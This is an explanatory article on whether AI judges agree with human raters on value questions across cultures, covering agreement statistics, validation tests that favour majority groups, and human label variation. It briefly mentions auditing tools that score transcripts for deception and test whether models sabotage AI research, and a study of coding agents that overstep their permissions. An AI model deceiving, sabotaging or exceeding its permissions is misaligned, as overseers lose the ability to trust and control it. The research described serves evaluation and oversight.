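# Agreement between AI judges and human raters across value domains and cultures

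## What is an automated judge, and what is a value domain?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An automated judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of another model in place of a human rater. Developers began using automated judges because chatbots answer open questions, which have no answer key, and because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive.

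People trust an automated judge mostly because its scores agree with those of human raters. Much of the evidence for that agreement comes from tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics. That evidence does not show whether a judge also agrees with people on questions of value, such as how an employee should treat a superior, or whether it agrees equally well with people from different cultures.

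### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives the prompt (what the user asked), the response (what the other model answered) and a rubric (the written criterion and scale for scoring). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, includes a typical template. It instructs the judge to write out its reasoning step by step, then give the response a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

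In other set-ups, the judge assigns a label, such as pass or fail, or chooses the better of two responses or declares a tie. With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to define what a score of 7 means, but the work grows quickly because ten responses make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. For factual questions, the designer can also give the judge a correct answer to grade against.

Many recent systems break the rubric into a checklist. In the scheme of *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge gives each criterion *k* a verdict *a*ₖ of 1 (met) or 0 (not met), each criterion carries a weight *w*ₖ, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

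$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for workplace advice has three criteria: the response answers the question (weight 3), it shows respect for the manager (weight 2), and it is brief (weight 1). A response that meets only the first and last criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge also counts it as respectful, it scores 1. A third of the score depends on one yes-or-no verdict about respect, and people differ about what respect requires.

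### Where judges work in 2026

Researchers who study text generation now use automated judges more often than human raters. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers from four conferences. Automated judges graded outputs in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation.

Leaderboards rank models by their test results and rely on judges where a program cannot check the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such ranking, an index of nine evaluations, mainly in English. In the evaluation for office work, judges check each finished document against pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare pairs of documents on depth of analysis and professional presentation. For each verdict, the company uses a panel of three judges built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,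 to limit any bias a judge has toward its own model family. The panel would not correct for a bias that all three models share, such as a preference for one style of "professional" presentation.

A judge's verdicts can serve as the reward for training another model. In mathematics or code, software can check an answer against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers have turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks. A judge assesses each criterion, and a formula like the one above combines the verdicts into a single number. The model being trained then learns to produce whatever raises that number.

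Safety audits also use automated judges. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. An auditor model simulates a scenario for the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops the tool, and its current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios. Human reviewers use the judge's scores to find the most concerning transcripts, so the judge's standard of what is concerning affects which transcripts people read.

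### How researchers usually validate a judge

Researchers usually check a judge by having people rate a sample of the responses it has rated, then computing a single figure for how well the two sets of ratings match. The figure may be a percentage, a correlation, or a coefficient that corrects for agreement by chance.

The practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its test set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science knowledge, and humanities and social science. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and another asks for the value of a polynomial. Six models answered all 80. The rater pool, meaning the people whose ratings serve as the reference, consisted of 58 people, mostly graduate students. They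 cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters, one from each group being compared, vote the same way on a randomly chosen question. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the human raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. When ties were included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models being judged, from 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for those furthest apart.

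GPT-4 is several generations old, but researchers still rely heavily on the result. In October 2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on an AI coach for dental hygiene, cited the figure of over 80% but added that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. The original study supports only the fairly narrow claim that a strong model agreed with graduate students about as often as they agreed with each other on which chatbot had been more helpful. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had largely neglected safety, and none of their eight categories is devoted to value questions.

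Many later papers use a judge without comparing it with human ratings. Yang and colleagues found that 16% of the 2025 papers made this comparison, or roughly one in three of those that used a judge. In 70 papers that the team read by hand, judges' ratings correlated moderately with people's on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. A high correlation on "quality" is therefore weak evidence about a narrower criterion such as "appropriateness".

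The checks that are done are often small. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used a judge to score 480 responses from 0 to 3. Its author, an expert in econometrics, rated 50 of them without seeing the judge's scores, and all 50 came from one model under one condition. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two other language models as raters. Pools like these may be adequate for technical questions, where an expert can be right, but they cannot represent a population's view of good manners.

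A validation also does not automatically carry over to a new setting. *Dear Algo* (2026), which is about search and recommendation, treats the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold. A validation covers only that combination. For value questions, the list should also include the rater pool.

### Value domains and the frameworks behind them

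A value domain is a set of questions about one area of values, such as hierarchy and authority, individualism and collectivism, or the expression of emotion. Studies of language models mostly take their domains from four frameworks that social scientists built to compare countries.

Geert Hofstede's framework, the most common of them, scores countries on six dimensions, usually from 0 to 100. Power distance is how much people accept and expect unequal power. Individualism is how much people look after themselves rather than live as members of groups with mutual duties. Indulgence versus restraint, the closest of the six to a dimension of emotion, is how freely a society lets people gratify their desires and enjoy life. The other three are uncertainty avoidance, drive for achievement, and long-term orientation.

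Shalom Schwartz's framework describes individuals by ten basic values and societies by seven dimensions. Among the societal dimensions, hierarchy is opposed to egalitarianism, and embeddedness in the group is opposed to autonomy. Schwartz divides autonomy into intellectual autonomy, the freedom to pursue one's own ideas, and affective autonomy, the freedom to seek pleasant experiences. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) reported scores for both the individual values and the societal dimensions, using managers and professionals in 50 societies.

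GLOBE, a research programme on leadership, surveyed managers in about 60 societies on nine dimensions, including power distance and two forms of collectivism, one for institutions and one for families and close groups. None of the dimensions is for emotion, though assertiveness covers how confrontational people are with each other. The survey has separate questions about how things are in a society and how they should be. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model outputs, cites an earlier study in which several language models together scored responses along GLOBE's dimensions.

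Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used data from the World Values Survey to draw a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, which include deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values to self-expression values. Self-expression here covers individual autonomy, tolerance and participation, and neither axis measures how openly people show their feelings.

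All four frameworks thus have scales that roughly fit hierarchy and individualism, but not emotional expression. Indulgence and affective autonomy are about enjoyment, not whether one should weep or shout in front of colleagues, so a study of emotional expression needs a separate measure.

To test a value dimension, researchers write or collect questions or statements that people at its two ends would respond to differently. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 requests for advice on each of five Hofstede dimensions (all but indulgence) and requires the models to choose a side. One request is about whether quarrelling children should compete for their toys or negotiate. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) uses 281 statements from an online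 debating site. American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned and Chinese models tended to disagree, which the researchers interpreted as a difference in power distance.

That reading takes some judgment. Negru and colleagues had four people, from the United States, the European Union and Eastern Europe, check a sample of the labels. On a scale from −2 to +2, two raters differed on average by 1.16 points about what a statement implied for power distance and by 1.20 for individualism, compared with 0.50 for long-term orientation. Four people are very few, but the result suggests that power distance and individualism are hard to label, regardless of how accurate a judge is.

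The main criticism of all these frameworks is that a country's average is a poor guide to any one person's values. For example, acceptance of hierarchy might follow a bell curve of the same width in two countries, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A random person from the more hierarchical country would then be more accepting of hierarchy than a random person from the other only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. Values within a country also vary with age, class, region and occupation, so three or four raters cannot represent a nation.

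Popular images of countries can be wrong about the averages too. In the data that Kharchenko and colleagues used, Japan and the United States have similar scores for individualism, yet the models they tested mostly gave collectivist answers for Japan and individualist ones for the United States. The frameworks are still useful for choosing questions on which groups are likely to differ, but only actual ratings can show whether the groups do differ, and by how much.

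### One answer, two countries

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that their manager is about to present a wrong figure to the whole department, and asks what to do. The chatbot advises correcting the manager during the meeting. An automated judge scores this advice for "appropriateness" from 1 to 5. A hundred raters in country A, where power distance is low, and a hundred in country B, where it is high, score it on the same scale. The judge and both groups of raters also score two other pieces of advice. The numbers in this example are invented.

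| Advice to the employee | Judge | Raters in A (average) | Raters in B (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the manager in the meeting | 5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Raise the error privately | 4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Say nothing | 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

To test whether the judge is consistent, the researchers run it again on the same advice and see whether it gives another 5. This is cheap because it needs no human raters, but it proves little, since even a strong judge can repeat the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 responses three times each. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses and the other for 92.3%, yet their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the gap, because the average correlation between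 any two of them was 0.97. Both judges were older models, and stronger ones may well do better.

To measure whether the judge agrees with people, we can compare the three pieces of advice two at a time and count how often the judge and a rater rank the same one higher. For simplicity, we assume that every rater ranks the advice as their country's average does. The judge matches raters in A on all three pairs and raters in B on one, because the judge and the raters in B both rank a private word above silence. With equal numbers of raters from each country, agreement is 67%.

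A judge's agreement rate depends on which raters are recruited. If nine raters in ten come from A, the same judge with the same scores reaches 93%, which would look excellent next to the 85% in the MT-Bench study. If nine in ten come from B, it reaches 40%, which is worse than guessing. The agreement rate doesn't show whether B's view should count as much as A's.

Published validations often give too little information to tell which people an AI judge was compared with. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 judges, is more open than most in warning that its human ratings may reflect the perspectives of a North American pool. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025, using a language model first checked against 41 hand-coded papers. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90% of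 the tasks, but the raters' language proficiency for only 24%, and they often left out age, gender and nationality. Papers that used human ratings to evaluate models documented them less fully than papers that built datasets. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasised human annotation.

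## What do agreement scores measure, and what do they hide?

A judge's agreement rate depends on the formula as well as on the raters. Researchers use several formulas, and the same ratings can look excellent under one and poor under another. The choice matters a great deal when we compare value domains, because people object to responses often in some domains and rarely in others, and their scores may be spread out or bunched together. Under several formulas, those differences change the agreement rate even if the judge is equally good in every domain.

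### Agreement on labels

Raw agreement is the share of items to which the judge and a rater give the same label. It is easy to understand, but two raters who label at random still agree some of the time, and very often if both favour the same label.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their usual label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Suppose the judge and the rater each call half of the items "fine" and half "offensive". By chance they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, that is 30 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.60. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative kappa means it is worse. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, says that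 kappa is usually read as moderate from 0.6 to 0.8 and strong above 0.8, but these cut-offs are only conventions.

Kappa is usually much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Some gap is normal. The 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4, with ties included, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49.

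Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters. It also tolerates missing ratings, so it suits projects in which different people rate different items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Every mismatch between labels counts as 1, while a mismatch between scores can count as the square of the difference between them.

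### Agreement on scores

If a person gives a response 6 out of 7, a judge that gives it 5 is closer than a judge that gives it 1. Plain kappa treats both as equal disagreements. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily, usually by the square of the difference between the two scores.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the person's, in points on the scale. The Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other.

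The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has two common versions. If one rater is always stricter than another by the same amount, the absolute-agreement version counts this as disagreement and the consistency version does not.

A hypothetical example shows what each measure detects. People score 100 responses from 1 to 5, with 20 responses at each score. The judge uses a scale that runs to 7 and scores every response two points higher than people do.

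| Measure | Result for this judge | Does it notice the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | Yes |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.50 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.34 | Yes |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 points | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.50 | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | No |
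| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | No |

This judge has a calibration error, meaning that it misuses the scale. The error is harmless if we only want to know which of two responses is better, but if a system blocks every response that scores below 3, many responses that people would score at 1 or 2 will pass.

A correlation alone doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that reported correlations between a judge and experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. The review warns that these figures show whether the judge preserved the experts' ordering, not whether it gave the same labels. In *Judge's Verdict*, 36 of the 54 judges compared reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in line with or above the human raters' agreement with one another.

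Some studies report several measures for this reason. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) used an intraclass correlation to check the human raters against one another, then a correlation and a mean absolute error to compare the judge with them. The judge's scores were on a different scale, so the researchers first stretched them to fit the human scale of 1 to 5. The mean absolute error therefore depends partly on the stretching.

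### When one label is rare

In an invented example, an automated judge labels 100 responses in each of two value domains. People rarely find a response offensive in domain A, but they object to half the responses in domain B.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people both say "fine" | 88 | 40 |
| Judge and people both say "offensive" | 3 | 40 |
| Only the judge says "offensive" | 2 | 10 |
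| Only people say "offensive" | 7 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 91% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The judge does better in domain A by raw agreement but better in domain B by kappa, because "fine" is so common in A. The judge calls 95% of the responses in A fine and people call 90% fine, so they would agree on 86% by chance. A judge that called every response in A fine would reach 90% raw agreement without detecting anything, and its kappa would be 0.

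Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and researchers still disagree about whether the judge or the formula is at fault. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their permissions, several judges had kappas near or below zero on very rare kinds of violation. After reading the judges' reasoning, the researchers attributed this mainly to the formula, because a few disagreements on rare cases had pulled kappa down. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one label dominates its validation sets by design. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which are much less sensitive to a dominant label.

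Those alternatives can also mislead. In the example above, PABAK is 0.82 in domain A and 0.60 in B, and AC1 is 0.90 and 0.60, so A again scores higher. But in A, the judge that calls everything fine would score 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1, which is very misleading for a safety check. The example judge's low kappa in A reflects a real failure, since it missed seven of the ten responses that people found offensive.

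But a kappa based on ten offensive responses is unstable. If the judge had correctly flagged two more of them, raw agreement would have risen only from 91% to 93%, but kappa from 0.36 to 0.55.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a different measure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's success rates on the two labels. In domain A the judge is right on 30% of the offensive responses and 98% of the fine ones, so its balanced accuracy is 64%, compared with 80% in B. A judge that labels every response "fine" scores 50%. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common each label is, but it treats the human label as the truth, which is reasonable for a factual error and much less reasonable for a question about manners. The four counts in the table are worth publishing whichever coefficient a study reports, because readers can calculate all the others from them.

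Real judges show the same reversal. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge chatbot responses on six yes-or-no criteria, including refusal, safety and cultural sensitivity. In one group of 300 requests, users wanted advice in regulated fields such as finance, or a decision about a person. The other group had 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The study had no human labels, so its figures measure only agreement among the judges.

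| Criterion (English responses) | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Regulated advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

On refusal, raw agreement is higher for regulated advice than for violence, but alpha is much lower. The chatbot almost never refused to give advice, so the judges nearly always agreed on "no refusal". An alpha of 0.40 in such a case depends on a handful of responses. The study also compared each judge's verdicts across six languages. GPT-4o mini rated every piece of advice safe in every language, so raw agreement was 100%, and alpha could not be calculated because the verdicts did not vary.

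The alpha of −0.04 for safety has a different cause. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the advice unsafe because a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, a standard the other judges did not apply. So an alpha near zero can come from a clear difference in standards as well as from guessing, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which.

### When a study pools several domains

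A single correlation across several domains can be high even if the judge can't rank responses within any of them.

Suppose people give responses about hierarchy an average of 2 and responses about individualism an average of 6, and the judge's averages are the same. Both domains have equal numbers of responses. Within each domain the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores are unrelated to people's. The domain averages lie 2 points either side of the overall average, so the variance between domains is 2² = 4, and the variance within them is 1. Only the part between domains is shared:

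$$r = \frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.8$$

The judge has learned only that one topic gets higher scores than the other, yet its correlation with people is 0.8.

A low pooled figure can hide variation too. Tiwari found an overall correlation of 0.28 for the weaker judge, but the correlation was 0.59 for factual questions, 0.16 for writing and 0.03 for mathematics.

The problem affects *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024), one of the first attempts to use automated judges for cultural values. *LLM-GLOBE* asked eight American and Chinese models open questions based on GLOBE's nine dimensions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit. A jury of four models then scored each answer from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. Two jurors were American (GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) and two were Chinese (Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b).

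Karinshak and colleagues used human scores to decide how much weight each juror should have. A panel of English and Chinese speakers scored 216 answers and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers fitted a regression to 144 of these answers and tested it on the other 72. The weighted jury's test scores had a mean absolute error of 0.64 points and an *R*² of 0.88, meaning they accounted for 88% of the variance in the human scores. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the jury was reasonably accurate and consistent with people.

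The 72 answers cover nine dimensions, or about eight answers each, and the dimensions have very different averages. In the main results, American models' answers averaged 2.4 for power distance and 6.8 for gender egalitarianism. The pooled figure of 0.88 therefore comes partly from differences between topics, and it can't show how well the jury agreed with people on any single dimension, such as power distance.

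The jury may still have agreed with people within dimensions. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, differences between dimensions account for only about 30% to 40% of the variance in the jury's scores. If the same was roughly true of the test answers, the jury could hardly have reached 0.88 without agreeing with people within at least some dimensions. A separate figure for each dimension would have measured this directly, but eight answers are too few for a reliable figure.

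The regression gave GPT-4 a weight of 0.62 and Claude 0.43, while Ernie got −0.02 and Qwen 0.01. In practice, two American models produced the scores of a jury designed to represent both the United States and China. The near-zero weights don't prove that the Chinese models judged badly, because a regression also gives little weight to a juror whose scores mostly repeat information in the other jurors' scores.

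### Narrow ranges and noisy raters

A correlation also falls when the items are so similar that people's scores vary little, which statisticians call restricted range. Suppose a judge's scores equal people's scores plus random error, and the correlation is 0.8. In a second domain, the judge makes errors of the same size, but people's scores are only half as spread out. The correlation there is 0.55, even though the mean absolute error hasn't changed, because the errors are larger relative to the spread in people's scores.

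This can easily happen with values. If nearly all the responses in a domain are polite, nearly all the scores for politeness will be high. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports this problem in a study of advice to managers, where the judge and the experts both gave scores close to the top of the scale, leaving few differences to rank. The *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses Japan's national school tests, has a more extreme case. The researchers compared the marks that GPT-4o and two human graders gave to several models. The correlation across models was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. But the Japanese test had only four open questions, and the human graders gave the models similar marks, around 25%, so the result is very weak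 evidence about GPT-4o's ability to grade Japanese.

A judge's agreement with human raters also means little unless we know how well people agree with one another on the same items, which is the human ceiling. A judge's kappa of 0.5 is poor if human raters reach 0.9 with one another, but about as good as we can expect if they reach 0.5.

Comparisons with the ceiling are often unfair to the human raters. In the study of managerial advice, the average correlation between two of the 16 experts was 0.16, while the judge's correlation with the average of all 16 was 0.72. The researchers concluded that the judge matched the experts' combined opinion better than one expert matched another. That is true, but the average is an easier target because averaging 16 ratings cancels out much of the individual variation. If the experts are interchangeable, a correlation of 0.16 between pairs implies that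 a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still higher, but by a smaller margin.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, made the fairer comparison. For each of 36 participants, the researchers calculated the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. A judge built on GPT-5 did better than 29 of the 36, and it took about two people to match it. Adding more people considerably improved the match with the whole group, but averaging the judge's scores over several runs helped only a little.

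Unreliable ratings also put a mathematical limit on any correlation. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of its variance that would reappear with a new set of similar raters. If the judge's reliability is *R*ⱼ and the human ratings' is *R*ₕ, the correlation we observe is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_J R_H}$$

Suppose a perfectly repeatable judge has a true correlation of 0.8 with people's views in two domains. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.8 in one domain and 0.4 in the other, the observed correlations will be 0.72 and 0.51. This gap comes entirely from the difference in the reliability of the human ratings. For the 16 experts above, the formula gives a maximum correlation of about 0.87, so the judge's 0.72 was closer to the maximum than it looks.

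The formula treats disagreement between raters as noise. On value questions, some of that disagreement may reflect real differences of view, in which case a higher corrected figure is not necessarily more accurate.

### Can a judge take a human rater's place?

These coefficients don't include a threshold for how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of raters as well as a member of that group does.

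The test needs at least three people who have rated the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one person, then compare that person's rating and the judge's rating of each item with the ratings of the others. They calculate the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. Because the judge is cheaper, they give it an allowance of 10 to 20 percentage points, with the largest allowance when the raters are experts. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus the allowance. The researchers repeat this for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and pass the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

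Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On most of the datasets, at least one model passed, but with simple prompts none passed on MT-Bench, the dataset behind the often-quoted figure of over 80% agreement. A failure means only that the data did not show that the judge was good enough.

The test can pass a poor judge when most items have the same score. In a dataset of summaries, experts gave 89% of the items a 5 for consistency. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed on that criterion, although its correlation with the experts across the whole dataset was only 0.12, the lowest of the six. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answers 5 would pass. They suggest giving more weight to items with rarer scores and testing each domain separately.

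A more serious limitation for value questions is that the test rewards a judge for siding with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose between labels, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. Suppose seven raters come from country A and three from country B, and the two groups give opposite labels to every item. The table shows how many of the other nine raters each candidate matches.

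| Rater left out | That rater matches | A judge that follows A matches | A judge that follows B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven from A | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| One of the three from B | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The judge that follows A ties with every rater from A and clearly beats every rater from B. Because the allowance counts a tie as a win, this judge beats all ten raters and passes. The judge that follows B loses to seven of the ten and fails, although it represents B perfectly.

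*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a second version of the test that works even if different people rated different items. It checks whether replacing one human rating with the judge's would make a panel of raters noticeably less consistent. A program repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase the panel's disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. If the human raters have an alpha of 0.60, alpha may fall to 0.56 with the judge on the panel. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the increase in disagreement is below the 10% limit.

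Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Judges could fail even when human raters agreed closely with each other. Three people who rated the intensity of loneliness in texts had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with the best step-by-step judge cut it to 0.61.

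This version also favours the larger group. With seven raters from A and three from B, two randomly chosen raters agree 53% of the time. Adding a judge that follows A raises the panel's agreement, because that judge agrees with a random rater 70% of the time, while a judge that follows B agrees only 30% of the time and lowers it. In simulations with two groups of raters, Omar and colleagues found that judges following the larger group usually passed, while those following a much smaller group rarely did. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

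The researchers acknowledge this and recommend running the test within each group when different perspectives matter. They did so with DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

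These failures were all narrow, and with 13 tests some are likely by chance. The passes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the human raters' alpha was under 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, since a judge that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1.

A pass can also mean that the judge made the ratings more uniform. In 49 of the 71 passes, the panel was more consistent when it included the judge. The added consistency is an advantage if the raters' differences are mistakes, but a loss if they reflect different values. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant that fails a judge for raising agreement too much, but it needs many more items.

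### How many items does a comparison need?

About 100 items are often enough for a judge to pass either test in one domain, but it takes more items to show that the judge agrees with people better in one domain than in another.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 for individualism and 0.4 for hierarchy, and each domain has its own set of items. A study needs about 220 items per domain to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. If the correlations are 0.6 and 0.5, it needs about 760 per domain.

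Smaller samples give wider confidence intervals. For an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.68 with 220 items, from 0.39 to 0.75 with 50, and from −0.18 to 0.92 with eight, roughly the number per dimension in the test of the LLM-GLOBE jury. These calculations assume that the items are independent. Eight models' answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers to eight different questions.

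## Whom should a judge agree with when people disagree?

Whom a judge should agree with depends on why people disagree. If some raters have made mistakes, the judge should match what careful raters would say. If raters hold different values, no single label represents them all, and whoever builds the judge must either choose a group for it to agree with or ask it to predict the distribution of views. Most validations take a majority vote without discussing this choice. Tests such as ALTRA-TEST also favour a judge that agrees with the larger group, unless researchers run them within each group.

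Human raters can disagree widely. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites two well-known datasets in which agreement between raters (kappa) was only 0.27 on the emotions in online comments and 0.46 on hate speech.

### The case against one true label

People who build datasets have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise around it. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, trace the statistical version to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. The model gives each item a hidden true label *z* and each rater *j* a set of error rates *a*ⱼ. The probability of the labels *y* that we observe for an item is then:

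$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_z p(z)\prod_{j=1}^{n} p(y_j \mid z, a_j)$$

A computer searches for the rater error rates that make the whole set of observed labels most probable, then uses those rates to infer the true labels. This is a sensible way to find careless raters on factual questions. On a question of manners, it can mistake a consistent minority for unreliable raters, because the model treats all disagreement as error.

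In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged the assumption with evidence from a task that looks factual. They asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed. One sentence linked a contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure, and raters split between "cause" and "side effect", both reasonable readings. Another said that when antibiotics were scarce, DDT had been used against the insects that spread typhus. Raters disagreed about whether it expressed a relation between antibiotics and typhus, but they all agreed on a sentence that said directly that antibiotics treat typhus. The amount of disagreement thus showed how clear each sentence was.

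Neither stricter guidelines nor expert raters, two common remedies for disagreement, helped much. Stricter guidelines raised agreement, but partly by forcing raters to give answers they might not believe. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was true, even though the sentence didn't express it.

Aroyo and Welty's evidence shows that some questions have several reasonable answers, which is all we need for questions about manners. It doesn't support their stronger claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative.

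In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the current term, "human label variation", for plausible variation between raters, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an uncertain rater or a real difference of opinion. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors, such as lapses of attention, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that only one view can be right.

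*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority voting has a further problem when different people rate different items. Suppose 60% of people find a certain phrase offensive, and three randomly chosen people rate each post that contains it. The majority will call a post offensive about 65% of the time. Two posts with the same phrase will therefore get opposite labels about 46% of the time, just because different people rated them. The majority also outvotes people with rare but relevant experience. In a study the paper cites, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets labelled the tweets differently from graduate students.

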